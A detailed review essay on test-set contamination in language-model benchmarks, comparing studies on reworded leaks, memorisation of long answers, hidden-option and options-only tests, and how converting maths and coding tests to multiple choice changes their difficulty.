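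Their main experiment shows that a model's average score can be close to correct while its results on individual questions are far off. They trained Llama 2 7B on half of the GSM8K test, then tried to suppress memorised answers by changing how the model picks its next token, without changing the questions. With one of these methods, LNE-blocking, the model's average score came within 2.4 points of the clean model's, but its chance of solving an individual question still differed from the clean model's by 18.8 points on average. It did too well on some questions and too badly on others, and these errors almost cancelled out (10.4 points against 8.4).

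Hou and colleagues group the questions by how often the clean model solves them and give each group equal weight. Otherwise, a method that made the model fail everything would look good on the many questions the clean model rarely solves. By this measure, LNE-blocking left a gap of 0.2932, not much smaller than the 0.3261 without any method. The same check would be useful for converted tests, which could restore the right average or ranking even if the contaminated model still recognised some old answers and did unusually badly on other questions.

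### Two opposite results on rewording

Rewording removed the whole benefit of a leak in one recent experiment and hardly reduced it in another. In the first, *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2026), models of up to 344 million parameters improved sharply on the original MATH problems when their training data contained around 100 copies of the test. Schaeffer and colleagues then either reworded the problems but kept the numbers, or kept the wording but changed the numbers and answers. With anywhere from 0 to 316 copies in the training data, the models solved at most two of the 5,000 reworded problems (0.04%) and none of those with new numbers. Models trained with the leak did no better on the altered problems than models trained without it.

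In the second experiment, Spiesberger and colleagues repeated their training of Olmo 3 with items that had the same meaning as the test items but different wording. For MuSR, they kept the logical structure and answer of each murder mystery and had GPT-4 write a new story around it. Training on the new stories for half of the test raised accuracy on the original versions from 66.0% to 85.8%, almost the 87.9% reached by training on exact copies. For the Python exercises in MBPP, training on different working solutions raised accuracy from 46.4% to 55.1%, compared with 63.0% for exact copies.

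They also tried a smaller number of duplicates, based on how often such duplicates occur in Olmo's real training data. They put 500 new MuSR stories, four for each leaked item, into a set of 10,000 training examples. Three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters scored 13 to 17 points higher on the leaked items than models trained on clean examples alone, and 10 to 11 points higher on the other half of the test. Part of the gap for Olmo arose because the clean model got worse during training.

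The gains on the other half resolve much of the apparent conflict. After training on the new stories, Olmo scored 85.8% on the items it had seen in another form and 86.2% on those it had not seen at all. For MBPP, the figures were 55.1% and 53.6%. Nearly all of the improvement therefore came from learning the kind of task rather than particular items. With the smaller dose, the gain was 3.3 to 5.5 points larger on the leaked items, which suggests some item-specific advantage. Schaeffer and colleagues' models got no such general improvement from the leak, so no gain remained once rewording stopped them from using memorised answers.

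The improvement on MuSR is still a problem for anyone comparing models, because it didn't extend to True Detective, another set of mystery stories. However, Olmo scored close to chance on True Detective, so that test could have missed a real improvement. The improvement on MBPP looks more like learning to program, because the different solutions also raised the HumanEval score from 55.3% to 67.0%, while exact copies didn't raise it.

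### Model size, training and type of task

Differences between the two experiments, including model size, could explain the remaining conflict. Olmo 3 has about 20 times as many parameters as the largest model that Schaeffer and colleagues trained. Their models could hardly solve a single competition problem without a leak, so they may have been too weak to recognise a reworded problem as the same one. Larger models can clearly still get some benefit from a leak when the wording changes. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, resistance on GSM8K was 0.748 without a rewrite, 0.750 after they changed the sentence structure and 0.748 after they used synonyms. Rewording did not undo the effect of the leak on those models, although some of that effect may have been practice.

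Hou and colleagues leaked reworded GSM8K questions with the original solutions, then tested on the original questions. For Llama 2 7B, the gap from the clean model was 0.2549, compared with 0.3261 when they leaked the original wording. Most of the effect therefore remained when only the question was reworded.

But size can't be the whole explanation, because Olmo 3 gained little from reworded items on ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles. Training on exact copies raised its accuracy on the leaked puzzles from 36.9% to 48.4%, while training on reworded copies raised it only to 39.2%. When Spiesberger and colleagues also shuffled the clues and replaced the categories, accuracy fell to 28.0%. They suspect that the combined changes made the training puzzles too different from the originals. The result is hard to interpret because Olmo's earlier training data already contained about half of the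 test.

The stage of training could matter too. Schaeffer and colleagues included the MATH problems in their models' original training, while Spiesberger and colleagues trained a finished model on a concentrated set of examples with step-by-step reasoning from Claude Opus 4.5, a much stronger model. Such reasoning can teach a method as well as an answer. Schaeffer and colleagues also trained their contaminated models further on MATH's official training problems. This made the test solutions less predictable for models whose original training included more than 10 copies of the test, but in 14 of 17 cases it made solutions to problems with changed numbers more predictable. Later training can therefore weaken memorisation of the test while improving the underlying skill.

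The tasks also differ in how much a model has to remember to benefit from leaked questions. MuSR mysteries have two suspects each, so a model that guesses gets half of them right, and a vague association can be enough to improve its score. On a MATH problem, the model has to produce a whole solution that ends in the right answer. A test converted to multiple choice is closer to MuSR in this respect.

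Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues leaked the original questions and tested on reworded versions, as happens when someone rewrites a leaked benchmark, while Spiesberger and colleagues did the reverse. Leaking several versions of a question may also teach a model more about its content than leaking identical copies. No experiment has varied model size, training stage, task and which version was leaked one at a time, but the GSM8K results make it unlikely that rewording would protect a test from current models as completely as it did from the small ones.

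### Why long memorised answers break down

To recite a memorised solution, a model has to get every token right. If it has a 99% chance of getting each one right, it will complete a 20-token answer 82% of the time and a 400-token answer 2% of the time.

In real models, the chance of an error changes along the way. Schaeffer and colleagues measured the loss on each token of the correct solution, that is, the negative logarithm of its probability. In most of their models, the loss on token $t$ roughly follows

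$$\mathcal{L}_t\approx E+A\,t^{-\alpha}$$

where $E$ is a loss that never goes away and the second term shrinks as the model gets further into the solution. The more of a memorised text the model has already produced, the better it can predict the rest. Adding up the losses gives the approximate probability of producing a whole solution of $T$ tokens:

$$P(T)\approx\exp\left(-E(T-1)-\frac{A}{1-\alpha}\left(T^{1-\alpha}-1\right)\right)$$

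If $E$ is above zero, this probability falls exponentially with length. If $E$ is close to zero and $\alpha$ is at most 1, it falls more slowly but still approaches zero. If $E$ is close to zero and $\alpha$ is greater than 1, the losses shrink fast enough that their sum stays finite, and the model has a fair chance of finishing a solution of any length. With $A=0.5$ and $\alpha=2$, for example, that chance never drops below 61%. Only heavy contamination produced this last pattern.

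The formula applies to a model that samples its tokens at random. At a temperature of 0, the model always takes the most probable token, and solution length made almost no difference for heavily contaminated models. For the largest model with 316 copies of the test in its training data, raising the temperature to 1 reduced accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by nearly 100% on solutions of 400 tokens.

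A model reciting a memorized answer is most likely to go wrong in the first few tokens, when it has only the question to go on. This may be why rewording did so much damage on MATH, since it removes the familiar cue when the model depends on it most. A multiple-choice question scored by letter requires only one token. A contaminated model still has to match the remembered answer to the right option, but it does not have to reproduce that answer, so the answer's length no longer protects the test.

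## Tests that hide part of a multiple-choice question

Evaluators can check whether a finished model has memorised test items by hiding part of each item. If they hide a wrong option, the model should rarely be able to restore it unless it has seen the item. If they hide the question itself, a model that still picks the right answer must be using something other than the question. Neither test requires access to the training data. But success doesn't prove memorisation, because some options follow a guessable pattern and some right answers stand out among the wrong ones. When a benchmark is converted to multiple choice, its new options can be weak from the start, and models can become familiar with them later.

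### Restoring a hidden wrong option

Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2023) introduced Testset Slot Guessing, or TS-Guessing, in *Investigating Data Contamination in Modern Benchmarks for Large Language Models*. They masked one wrong option, showed the model the question and the other options, including the correct answer, and asked for the missing text. They hid a wrong option because a capable model can work out the correct one. There are usually many possible wrong options, so an exact match suggests that the model saw the item in training.

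One of their examples is an MMLU question asking which option is not a nonstate actor that threatens the United States. The correct answer is China. When they hid option C, ChatGPT filled in "Drug traffickers", the exact wording in the benchmark. The match is less surprising because every wrong option must be a nonstate actor that threatens the country, and only a few come readily to mind.

To reduce such guessing, Deng and colleagues left out questions with yes/no, true/false or mathematical options, and those with any two very similarly worded options. On the remaining MMLU questions, ChatGPT restored 52% of the hidden options exactly and GPT-4 restored 57%. On TruthfulQA, ChatGPT restored 12% and GPT-4 restored 10%, and neither restored more than 2% on HellaSwag or PIQA. The high rates on MMLU are strong evidence of memorisation, although its options are often shorter than HellaSwag's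 sentence endings and so easier to match exactly.

Low rates are weaker evidence that a model is uncontaminated, because a model can also fail this test by misunderstanding the task. LLaMA 2 13B restored none of the hidden MMLU options and Mistral 7B restored 1%, but Deng and colleagues found that most of the open models they tried gave the correct answer when asked for a wrong one, regardless of how the instructions were phrased. On WinoGrande, ChatGPT restored only 9% of the missing options, even though the missing option is normally a word in the sentence.

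Remembering the options is also only loosely related to answering correctly. On MMLU, how closely GPT-4's guess matched the hidden option had a correlation of 0.28 with whether it answered the question correctly, and on TruthfulQA the correlation was slightly negative. Similarly, when Hidayat and colleagues deliberately leaked test items to models, the models sometimes remembered an item's options without learning which was right.

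### TS-Guessing on newer models

*Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) used the method to test six models from 2024 and 2025 on 513 MMLU questions, nine from each subject. It also hid one long word in each question and asked the models to fill it in. The table gives the success rates in percent.

| Model | Option restored exactly | At least half of the option's tokens | Question word restored |
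|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 15.6 | 37.6 | 62.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 15.0 | 37.6 | 50.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0 | 76.6 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 19.9 | 43.5 | 60.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.1 | 37.0 | 54.3 |
| Qwen3-235B | 21.4 | 42.7 | 57.8 |

Reddy and Karmakar count a question as memorised if the model passes either of the last two tests, and report an average of 72.5%. This criterion is far too generous. Filling in a missing word is close to what language models learn to do on any text. In Deng and colleagues' own example of a masked question, "Where did [MASK] cookies originate?", someone who has never seen the benchmark could guess "fortune". Half of an option's tokens may also be common words or words shared with the other options, and Reddy and Karmakar describe no filter for guessable options. Exact restoration, the most informative of the three measures, averaged 14.2%.

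DeepSeek-R1's results probably reflect a scoring fault. Reddy and Karmakar think the model stored the ideas in the options without their wording. But in another of their experiments, it answered only 29.2% of ordinary MMLU questions correctly, close to chance, while *MMLU-CF* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists its MMLU score as 90.8%. R1 writes long reasoning before it answers. If the scoring program counted that reasoning as part of the answer, it would find many shared words but no exact matches.

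GPT-4o's 15.6% is much lower than the 57% for GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI may have cleaned its training data, but the two studies also used different prompts and selections of questions, so the figures don't show that memorisation declined.

Comparing results on new and published questions gives a better idea of how often models restore a hidden option by guessing. Islam, Baghbanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Benchmark Generation for Comprehensive Evaluation of Foundation Models*, had language models write 1,854 questions from textbooks on machine learning and finance. They then tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 on these questions and on three published benchmarks, showing each model the question and only the options before the hidden one. All three models restored far fewer options in the new questions than in the published ones, but they restored some even though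 the new questions had never been public.

Islam and colleagues suspect that some of the new questions contain a pattern. This is likely because they kept numerical and mathematical options, which Deng and colleagues had excluded. A model that sees the options 10, 20 and 30 may well guess that the missing one is 40. In a finance problem, a wrong option is often the answer someone would get by making a common mistake, such as forgetting to subtract a cost, and a capable model can calculate that answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro also wrote the new questions, so it may have been guessing what it would write itself. The same could happen with a converted test if a language model writes its distractors, as in CodeReviewQA.

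### When new options stop being new

New distractors are unfamiliar only until they enter training data. Once a developer publishes a converted test, web crawls can collect its questions with the options and correct letters, and a model trained on those pages can learn the letters directly. The leaked copy also has the same format as the test. In Palavalli and colleagues' experiment on the Children's Book Test, a leak gave a much larger advantage over the unleaked control when the formats matched.

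Some MMLU-Pro questions may already have entered training data. This harder version of MMLU came out in 2024 with ten options per question instead of four, and language models wrote many of the distractors. Two years later, the models tested by Islam and colleagues restored hidden options in its machine-learning questions more often than in newly written ones. The MMLU-Pro options may simply be easier to guess, but training on the published questions could also explain the result.

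Evaluators could use TS-Guessing to track this process. They would run it on a converted test before publication, when every success must be a guess, and repeat it with later models. They would also need to keep some converted questions secret. If the success rate rose only on the published questions, the options had probably leaked. If it rose equally on both sets, the newer models were probably just better at guessing.

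### Clues in the options

Consider four options without their question:

- A. Because of the weather
- B. Because inspectors found cracks in two of the cables that support the deck
- C. Because of a festival
- D. Because of traffic

Most readers would choose B, the correct answer, because it is longer and more detailed than the other options. The question, invented for this example, is why a city closed a bridge in March. Test writers often make the correct option precise so that nobody can dispute it, and put less effort into the others. Changing the order doesn't help, because the correct option is still longer and more detailed. A better distractor would be as specific as B, such as "Because heavy rain washed away the soil around one of the supports".

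To find out how often models can answer from the options alone, evaluators remove the question. *Does Question Really Matter?* (Cao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 open base models of 4 to 72 billion parameters this way on six benchmarks. Most models scored well above chance. Qwen2-72B got 48.8% on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, and InternLM-2.5-7B got 74.9% on HellaSwag. On ARC-Challenge, the 17 models averaged 38.4%.

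Cao and colleagues point out that almost every model kept more than half of its normal MMLU score. This sounds worse than it is, since a model that normally scores 50% would keep half of its score by guessing. A fairer measure is the share of the normal score above chance that remains:

$$\text{share kept}=\frac{A_{\text{hidden}}-A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{full}}-A_{\text{chance}}}$$

where $A_{\text{hidden}}$ is accuracy with part of the item hidden and $A_{\text{full}}$ is normal accuracy. Qwen2-72B normally scores 82.7% on MMLU, so it kept (48.8 − 25)/(82.7 − 25), or 41%. InternLM kept 78% on HellaSwag. Both figures are still high.

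### Memory as a cause of options-only success

Cao and colleagues examined three possible causes, starting with a preference for options in certain positions. Shuffling the options hardly changed the results (38.4% against 38.2% on ARC-Challenge), which rules this out as a major cause.

The second was the popularity of the correct answer, meaning that the model would choose it whatever the other options were. They kept each correct option but replaced the wrong ones with wrong options from other questions, staying within the same subject if the benchmark had subjects. Qwen2-72B fell from 48.8% to 35.3% on MMLU. Popularity could therefore explain some of the model's success, but much of that success depended on the original set of options.

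Cao and colleagues attribute the rest mainly to contamination, meaning that the model has memorised the set of options and its answer. To test this, they leaked questions from 15 subjects to a model and compared its options-only scores on those subjects with its scores on 15 others from the same benchmark.

| Model and benchmark | Leaked subjects, before | Leaked subjects, after | Other subjects, before | Other subjects, after |
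|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-7B, MMLU | 30.8% | 63.1% | 27.7% | 36.5% |
| LLaMA-3-8B, CMMLU (a Chinese counterpart) | 33.3% | 62.9% | 32.0% | 34.4% |

The leak raised scores by 23.5 points more on the leaked MMLU subjects than on the others, and the difference on CMMLU was 27.2 points. These gaps show that memorization can let a model answer correctly from the options alone. Scores also rose by 8.8 points on the unleaked MMLU subjects, which suggests that the training taught LLaMA-2 some general clues as well.

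Replacing the wrong options removes a set that the model may have memorised, but it also removes hints about the question. The options "metre, kilometre, light-year, astronomical unit" suggest a question about distances in space, even to a reader who has never seen it. Replacing three of them with unrelated options removes that hint. Either loss could explain the fall that Cao and colleagues observed, so the experiment doesn't show that memory is the main cause in models that nobody contaminated on purpose.

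Their detector has a similar problem. It shuffles the options four times and flags an item if the model picks the correct one at least twice without being shown the question. It reached an F1 score of 80%, but all the leaked items in that test came from HellaSwag and all the clean ones from MMLU. If the model had learned in training to spot HellaSwag's correct endings, the detector would also have flagged HellaSwag items that never leaked.

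This ambiguity is smaller on a newly converted test, because no model can have memorised the new set of options. An options-only score above chance must come from clues in the options or from recognising the old answer. Running the same options-only test on a model that wasn't trained on the original benchmark would help separate the two.

### Video questions without the video

Piercy, Chan and Dyanatkar (2026), in *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?*, gave Gemini 3.6 Flash the questions and options from six video benchmarks without the videos. It scored above chance on all six, by margins ranging from 6.2 points on Perception Test to 27.6 points on EgoSchema. On EgoSchema, where chance is 20%, it scored 47.6% without the videos and 80.6% with them. On average, its margin above chance without the videos was 29% of its margin with them.

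Some of this came from surface features. Piercy and colleagues tried five simple rules that use no model, such as choosing the longest option or the one that shares the most words with the question. The best rule for each benchmark scored 2.9 to 9.7 points above chance. These scores slightly overstate how well the rules work, because picking the best rule requires knowing the answers. Gemini still beat them by 10.8 points on average, so it was also using general knowledge, subtler clues or memory.

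Piercy and colleagues decline to call the result memorisation. That seems right, especially for Video-MME v2, which came out in April 2026, about three months before Gemini. There was little time to include the benchmark in Gemini's training data, but the model still scored 13.9 points above chance without the videos.

### Contamination, shortcuts and writing errors in 12 benchmarks

A model can score well without seeing the question by working it out from the options and then answering it, which takes real knowledge and is not a fault in the test. *BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool of the same name for checking multiple-choice tests. It has GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4.5 Sonnet answer from the options alone and guess the missing question, and it reports a shortcut only if the models choose the right option but guess the wrong question. On TruthfulQA,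 this reduced the share of suspicious items from 83% to 6%.

BenchMarker also searches the web for each item and uses language models to check it against 19 rules for writing exam questions. Balepur and colleagues ran it on up to 1,000 items from each of 12 benchmarks. It found 47% of TruthfulQA and 45% of MMLU online. In at least seven benchmarks, it found two or more writing errors in over 90% of the items. Tests that educators wrote for students had fewer writing errors but appeared online more often, partly because study sites copy them. The web search missed many items that human annotators could find, so the contamination figures are probably too low.

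Results on HellaSwag weaken the case that models succeed on options alone mainly because they memorized the items. Cao and colleagues measured their highest options-only score on HellaSwag, but BenchMarker found almost none of the benchmark online and detected shortcuts in 31% of its items. Models could still have trained on copies in dataset files that a web search does not find. A simpler explanation is that a language model wrote HellaSwag's wrong endings, and other models can tell them from the real ones. Any conversion that puts machine-written distractors beside a human-written answer risks creating the same shortcut.

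Balepur and colleagues then tested ten models and compared their accuracy on items with and without each flaw. The table gives averages over the benchmarks.

| Flaw | Accuracy with the flaw | Accuracy without it | Change in ranking after removing flawed items |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found online | 78% | 76% | None |
| Shortcut in the options | 73% | 77% | None |
| Two or more writing errors | 75% | 84% | Up to two places |

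They conclude that contamination tends to raise scores, but models did better on the items found online in only four of the 12 benchmarks. The largest meaningful gap was on MMLU, 85% against 75%, and it may have another cause, since widely copied questions could be easier. One other benchmark showed a gap of 20 points, with a perfect score on the online items, probably because there were very few of them. The unchanged ranking doesn't show that contamination is harmless, because if all ten models had seen the same public questions, their scores could all be too high without any change in order.

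Writing errors had a clearer effect. Models scored lower on badly written items in all 11 benchmarks that allowed a comparison. Removing those items moved Gemini 2.5 Pro from third place to first and Claude 4.5 Sonnet from second to fourth, while removing the same number of items at random moved no model by more than one place.

MMLU-Pro shows how a rewrite can add such errors. The ten models averaged 79% on MMLU and 63% on MMLU-Pro. Harder distractors may explain only part of that drop, because the share of items with more than one correct answer, as judged by BenchMarker, also rose from 10% to 22%. One question asks how much an element's atomic number changes after it emits certain particles. The official answer is "zero", but a language model had added "does not change" as a wrong option, so a model that picks that option loses a point for a correct answer. The share of items with implausible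 distractors also rose, from 7% to 17%, which would make those items easier.

Language models do not reliably repair the items. Balepur and colleagues asked three models to repair TruthfulQA questions, given a list of the errors in each. The share of questions with two or more errors fell from 97% to between 64% and 68%, but the models introduced a new error into more than half of the questions.

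### MMLU-CF: lost memory and added difficulty

MMLU-CF combines rewritten questions with a secret test set. Zhao and colleagues collected new multiple-choice questions from more than 1,000 websites instead of rewriting those in MMLU. GPT-4o then reworded each question, and a program shuffled the options and, in about half of the questions, replaced one with "None of the other choices". The researchers published 10,000 questions as a validation set and kept another 10,000 secret as the test set.

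Models scored much lower on the new test than on MMLU. GPT-4o fell from 88.0% to 73.4%, OpenAI's o1 from 92.3% to 80.3%, and Qwen2-72B from 82.3% to 63.7%. The top five models kept their order, while Qwen2-72B dropped seven places. Zhao and colleagues take the lower scores and changed rankings as evidence that the method works against contamination. However, they also chose harder questions. GPT-4o rated nearly a third of MMLU below level 4 for difficulty on a scale from 0 to 9, and they centred their selection on level 6.

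They also measured the effect of the rules on both sets of questions, so the fall in accuracy can be split into parts. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Questions | GPT-4o | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, original | 88.0 | 71.4 | 68.1 |
| MMLU, reworded and shuffled | 85.0 | 67.3 | 65.2 |
| MMLU, all three rules | 79.8 | 62.1 | 59.1 |
| MMLU-CF, before the rules | 79.8 | 65.3 | 63.8 |
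| MMLU-CF, reworded and shuffled | 77.9 | 62.8 | 61.8 |
| MMLU-CF, all three rules | 73.4 | 58.2 | 57.1 |

GPT-4o's score fell by 14.6 points in total. Switching to different questions, before any rewriting, accounted for 8.2 of those points. Rewording and shuffling accounted for another 1.9, and the "None of the other choices" rule accounted for 4.5. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that this last rule makes the questions harder.

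They argue that rewording and shuffling leave the difficulty unchanged, so any points lost under those two rules must have come from memorization. But models also lost points on MMLU-CF's less familiar questions, which suggests that rewriting itself lowers scores. If those questions were uncontaminated, subtracting the loss on MMLU-CF from the loss on MMLU would give the part due to memorization. For GPT-4o, this is 3.0 − 1.9, or 1.1 points. It is 1.6 points for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.9 for Llama-3.1-8B. With all three rules, the differences are between 1.8 and 2.3 points.

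These estimates cover only the memory that the rewrite removed. The rewrite removes the correct answer only when it puts "None of the other choices" in its place, which should happen in about one question in eight. In the rest, a model can still recognise the old answer. Some of the 8.2 points from changing the questions may therefore also reflect memory of MMLU, and some could reflect the harder selection, but the data can't separate the two. The new questions also came from public websites, so models may have seen some of them, which would make the estimates too low.

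Zhao and colleagues also gave 40 models only the question and checked whether they wrote the original options. On MMLU, about a tenth of the models matched between 1% and 5% of the options, and the rest matched fewer than 1%. After they applied the three rules, nearly all the models matched fewer than 1%. As with perplexity on CodeReviewQA, the lower match rate shows only that the text was less familiar.

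The secret test set offers more lasting protection than rewriting the questions does. When MMLU-CF came out, models scored about the same on its public and secret halves, which cover similar subjects and are similarly difficult. If later models do clearly better on the public half, contamination is the likely cause. The comparison works only while the secret half stays secret, but testing a commercial model through its developer's servers means sending the questions to that developer.

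## How conversion changed difficulty in mathematics and coding tests

In CodeReviewQA, conversion made the task easier for some models and harder for others. An older set of conversions helps to explain why. In *Multiple-Choice Questions are Efficient and Robust LLM Evaluators*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) converted the mathematics tests GSM8K and MATH and the programming tests HumanEval and MBPP to make scoring efficient and reliable, not to reduce contamination. The models they tested were released no later than spring 2024, so the scores are now useful mainly for comparing the formats.

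### Wrong answers as distractors

In the original GSM8K, a model writes out a solution and a program looks for the final number. In one problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day, and she eats three, bakes with four, and sells the rest for $2 each. Qwen1.5-14B-Chat replied with Python code that would have printed the right answer, 18, but it got no credit because it never stated the number in the required format. Other models repeated themselves until they reached the output limit. Multiple choice avoids these failures because the evaluator can always check which letter the model assigns the highest probability.

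To get distractors, Zhang and colleagues ran 60 open models on GSM8K and kept every wrong answer their program could read, which gave them more than ten per problem. The standard version, GSM-MC, has 1,319 test questions, each with the right answer and three of these wrong ones. For the duck problem, the options are 22, 64, 18 and 12. For MATH, the wrong answers came from models in five families, and algebra software removed any that were the right answer in another form, such as 2/4 for 1/2. The result, MATH-MC, has 4,914 test questions.

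The prompt shows five solved examples and ends with "Answer:". On the same machine, testing Qwen1.5-32B took 7 hours on GSM8K and 13 minutes on GSM-MC. GSM-MC was faster almost entirely because the model didn't have to write a solution, which is also the most likely reason the converted test was harder.

### The correction for guessing

LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct had the best score on GSM-MC, 61.1%, but some of its right answers may have been lucky. Suppose that a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses evenly among $N$ options on the rest. Its expected score $s$ is

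$$s=k+\frac{1-k}{N}$$

and solving for $k$ gives

$$k=\frac{s-1/N}{1-1/N}$$

With four options, $k=(0.611-0.25)/0.75$, or about 48%. Under this assumption, the model answered about 636 of the 1,319 questions correctly without guessing, guessed at the other 683 and got about 171 of those right by chance.

Meta reports that its model LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct scores 93.0% on the original GSM8K. A model that could solve 93% of the questions and chose randomly among four options on the rest should score 94.8% on the multiple-choice version. LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct scored about 34 points below that, so conversion made the test much harder for it, even though guessing could add to its score.

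The 48% is only a rough estimate, because the formula assumes that a model guesses evenly among the four options whenever it can't solve a question. A model that could solve nothing but always ruled out two wrong options would score 50%, and the formula would estimate that it could solve a third of the questions. The estimate can also be too low. The tiny model Flan-T5-60M scored 17.0% on GSM-MC, which implies that it could solve −11% of the questions, so something must have biased it toward wrong options.

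One possible reason is that models' mistakes look plausible to other models. In *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025) gave models the options without the questions on 15 benchmarks, including Zhang's conversions. Models scored below chance mostly on open-ended tests that had been given generated options. If LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct was also drawn to such wrong options, it could answer more than 48% of the questions without guessing.

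### No room for written working

The duck problem takes two steps: 16 − 3 − 4 = 9, and 9 × 2 = 18. In the original format, a model can write down the 9 and use it in the next step. In GSM-MC, it has to do both steps internally before answering with a single letter. Answering without written steps reduces accuracy only slightly on factual questions but a lot in mathematics. *To CoT or not to CoT* (2024) compared immediate answers with step-by-step reasoning for 14 models on 20 datasets, and found large benefits from reasoning mainly in mathematics and logic. On MMLU, accuracy was almost the same either way unless the question or the response contained an equals sign.

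The table compares Meta's scores for four of its models on the original tests with Zhang and colleagues' scores for the same models on the converted versions. All figures are percentages, and "corrected" means adjusted for guessing.

| Model | GSM8K | GSM-MC | GSM-MC, corrected | MATH | MATH-MC | MATH-MC, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B Chat | 25.7 | 26.3 | 1.7 | 3.8 | 26.5 | 2.0 |
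| Llama 2 70B Chat | 57.5 | 34.1 | 12.2 | 11.6 | 32.4 | 9.8 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 79.6 | 36.1 | 14.8 | 30.0 | 37.6 | 16.8 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 93.0 | 61.1 | 48.2 | 50.4 | 60.3 | 47.0 |

When the four models wrote out their working, all of them found GSM8K far easier than MATH. After conversion to multiple choice, the two tests were about equally hard. Corrected scores on GSM-MC were far lower than the original GSM8K scores, while those on MATH-MC were fairly close to the original MATH scores, except for Llama 3 8B.

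The options in MATH-MC may make up for some of the missing working. One question asks for the probability of rolling at most two sixes in five rolls of a die, and the options are 50/1296, 1/4, 625/648 and 1. More than two sixes is unlikely but possible, so the answer must be just below 1, which leaves 625/648 without any calculation. Another question asks for a common fraction, but one of its options is 1/1.67, which isn't one. In the duck problem, 22, 64 and 12 are harder to rule out without doing the sums. Models may also have remembered some answers from MATH, which had been public since 2021, and these scores don't show whether a model remembered an answer or eliminated the other options.

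Differences in set-up may explain some of the gaps in scores, but they are unlikely to explain a drop from 79.6% to 14.8%. Meta used eight worked examples for GSM8K and four for MATH, and Zhang and colleagues left out the special formatting that chat models normally get.

### Correlation and equal difficulty

Zhang and colleagues defend the conversion mainly by pointing out that models that did well on GSM8K also did well on GSM-MC. Across ten versions of GSM-MC with different model-made distractors and option orders, the average correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.859. With random numbers as distractors, mostly within 50% of the right answer, it was only 0.705. Squared, these correlations mean that GSM8K scores account for about 74% of the variation between models on GSM-MC with model-made distractors, and about 50% with random ones.

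Real mistakes probably make better wrong options than random numbers because models that reason badly are likely to choose them. A model that forgets the muffins in the duck problem gets 26. If 26 is among the options, the model will probably choose it and be wrong, as it would have been on the original test. If the options are the correct answer, 18, and three random numbers, the model has to choose again and may pick the right answer.

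Even a correlation of 1 would not show that the tests were equally hard. If three models scored 20%, 50% and 80% on one test and 10%, 25% and 40% on another, the correlation would be perfect although every score had halved. The four Llama models come close to this pattern. Their GSM8K and GSM-MC scores have a correlation of 0.84 and rank the models in the same order, yet Llama 3 8B solved four fifths of the problems in one format and little more than a third in the other. Conversion can also make a test easier without changing the order. In *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026), six models answered questions about one day's news in both formats. They scored 86.9% with options and 70–71% without, and ranked the same in both.

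The range of models tested also affects the correlation. On GSM-MC, 23 of the 60 models scored below 26%, no better than guessing. A test can produce a high correlation by separating such models from the strong ones, even if it often ranks similar models in the wrong order.

A correlation between models' scores in the two formats does not show that any one model gets the same questions right in both. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* compared Qwen2.5-7B's results on the hardest MATH problems with its results on Zhang's multiple-choice version. Agreement was only 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In 85% of the disagreements, the model chose the right option but had failed to produce the answer without the options.

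### From writing a program to predicting its output

Zhang and colleagues converted HumanEval and MBPP into PythonIO, a set of 1,684 test questions in which the model predicts what a given program returns. This format follows CRUXEval, an earlier test of code reasoning. They did not use the programs themselves as answer options because the questions would have been "outrageously long and very unnatural".

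One converted coding question shows a function that removes the first and last occurrence of a letter from a word, and asks what it returns for "hello" and "l". The options are "hell", "heo", "helo" and "hello". The right answer is "heo", and "helo" is the result after only the first of the function's two loops. In the original task, the model has to work out how to remove the letters, whereas in the converted question it only has to follow code that already does so.

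Zhang and colleagues state that PythonIO tests a different ability from HumanEval and MBPP and is not directly comparable with them. LLaMA-3-70B-Instruct scored 70.1% on PythonIO (60.1% after correction for guessing) and 81.7% on HumanEval, but because the tests measure different abilities, these scores do not show which format is harder.

Later work supports treating output prediction and code writing as separate abilities. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026) describes an experiment with an 8B version of CWM, a model trained on step-by-step records of running Python programs. Adding those records to the training data raised its score for predicting outputs on CRUXEval from 44.6% to 73.9%. After further training, it scored 18.4% on SWE-bench Verified with the records and 18.6% without them. SWE-bench Verified involves repairing large projects,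 which is much harder than writing a HumanEval function, so the result does not rule out a closer link between predicting the output of short programs and writing them.

CWM's results also show that the 2024 scores are far below what models can achieve. *Debugging code world models* (2026) reports that CWM correctly predicted the output of HumanEval programs 91.4% of the time without being given answer options. Unlike the models tested on PythonIO, it could write down the program's state at each step. On CRUXEval, strings such as "heo" made up 46% of the right answers but 73% of CWM's mistakes.

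Changing the task doesn't necessarily protect a benchmark from leaks. PythonIO takes its inputs and outputs from the original benchmarks' unit tests, which check whether a program returns the right result. A model trained on a complete copy of MBPP may have seen that this function turns "hello" into "heo", and could answer from memory without working through the code.

### Choosing among complete programs

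*CodeMMLU* (Manh, Chau and colleagues, 2024) converted HumanEval into multiple-choice questions that stay closer to the original task. Each question gives the description of a program and four complete candidates. The correct one is HumanEval's own solution, which a contaminated model could recognise. Language models wrote the distractors, and Manh and colleagues ran each one to check that it executed but passed fewer than half of the original tests.

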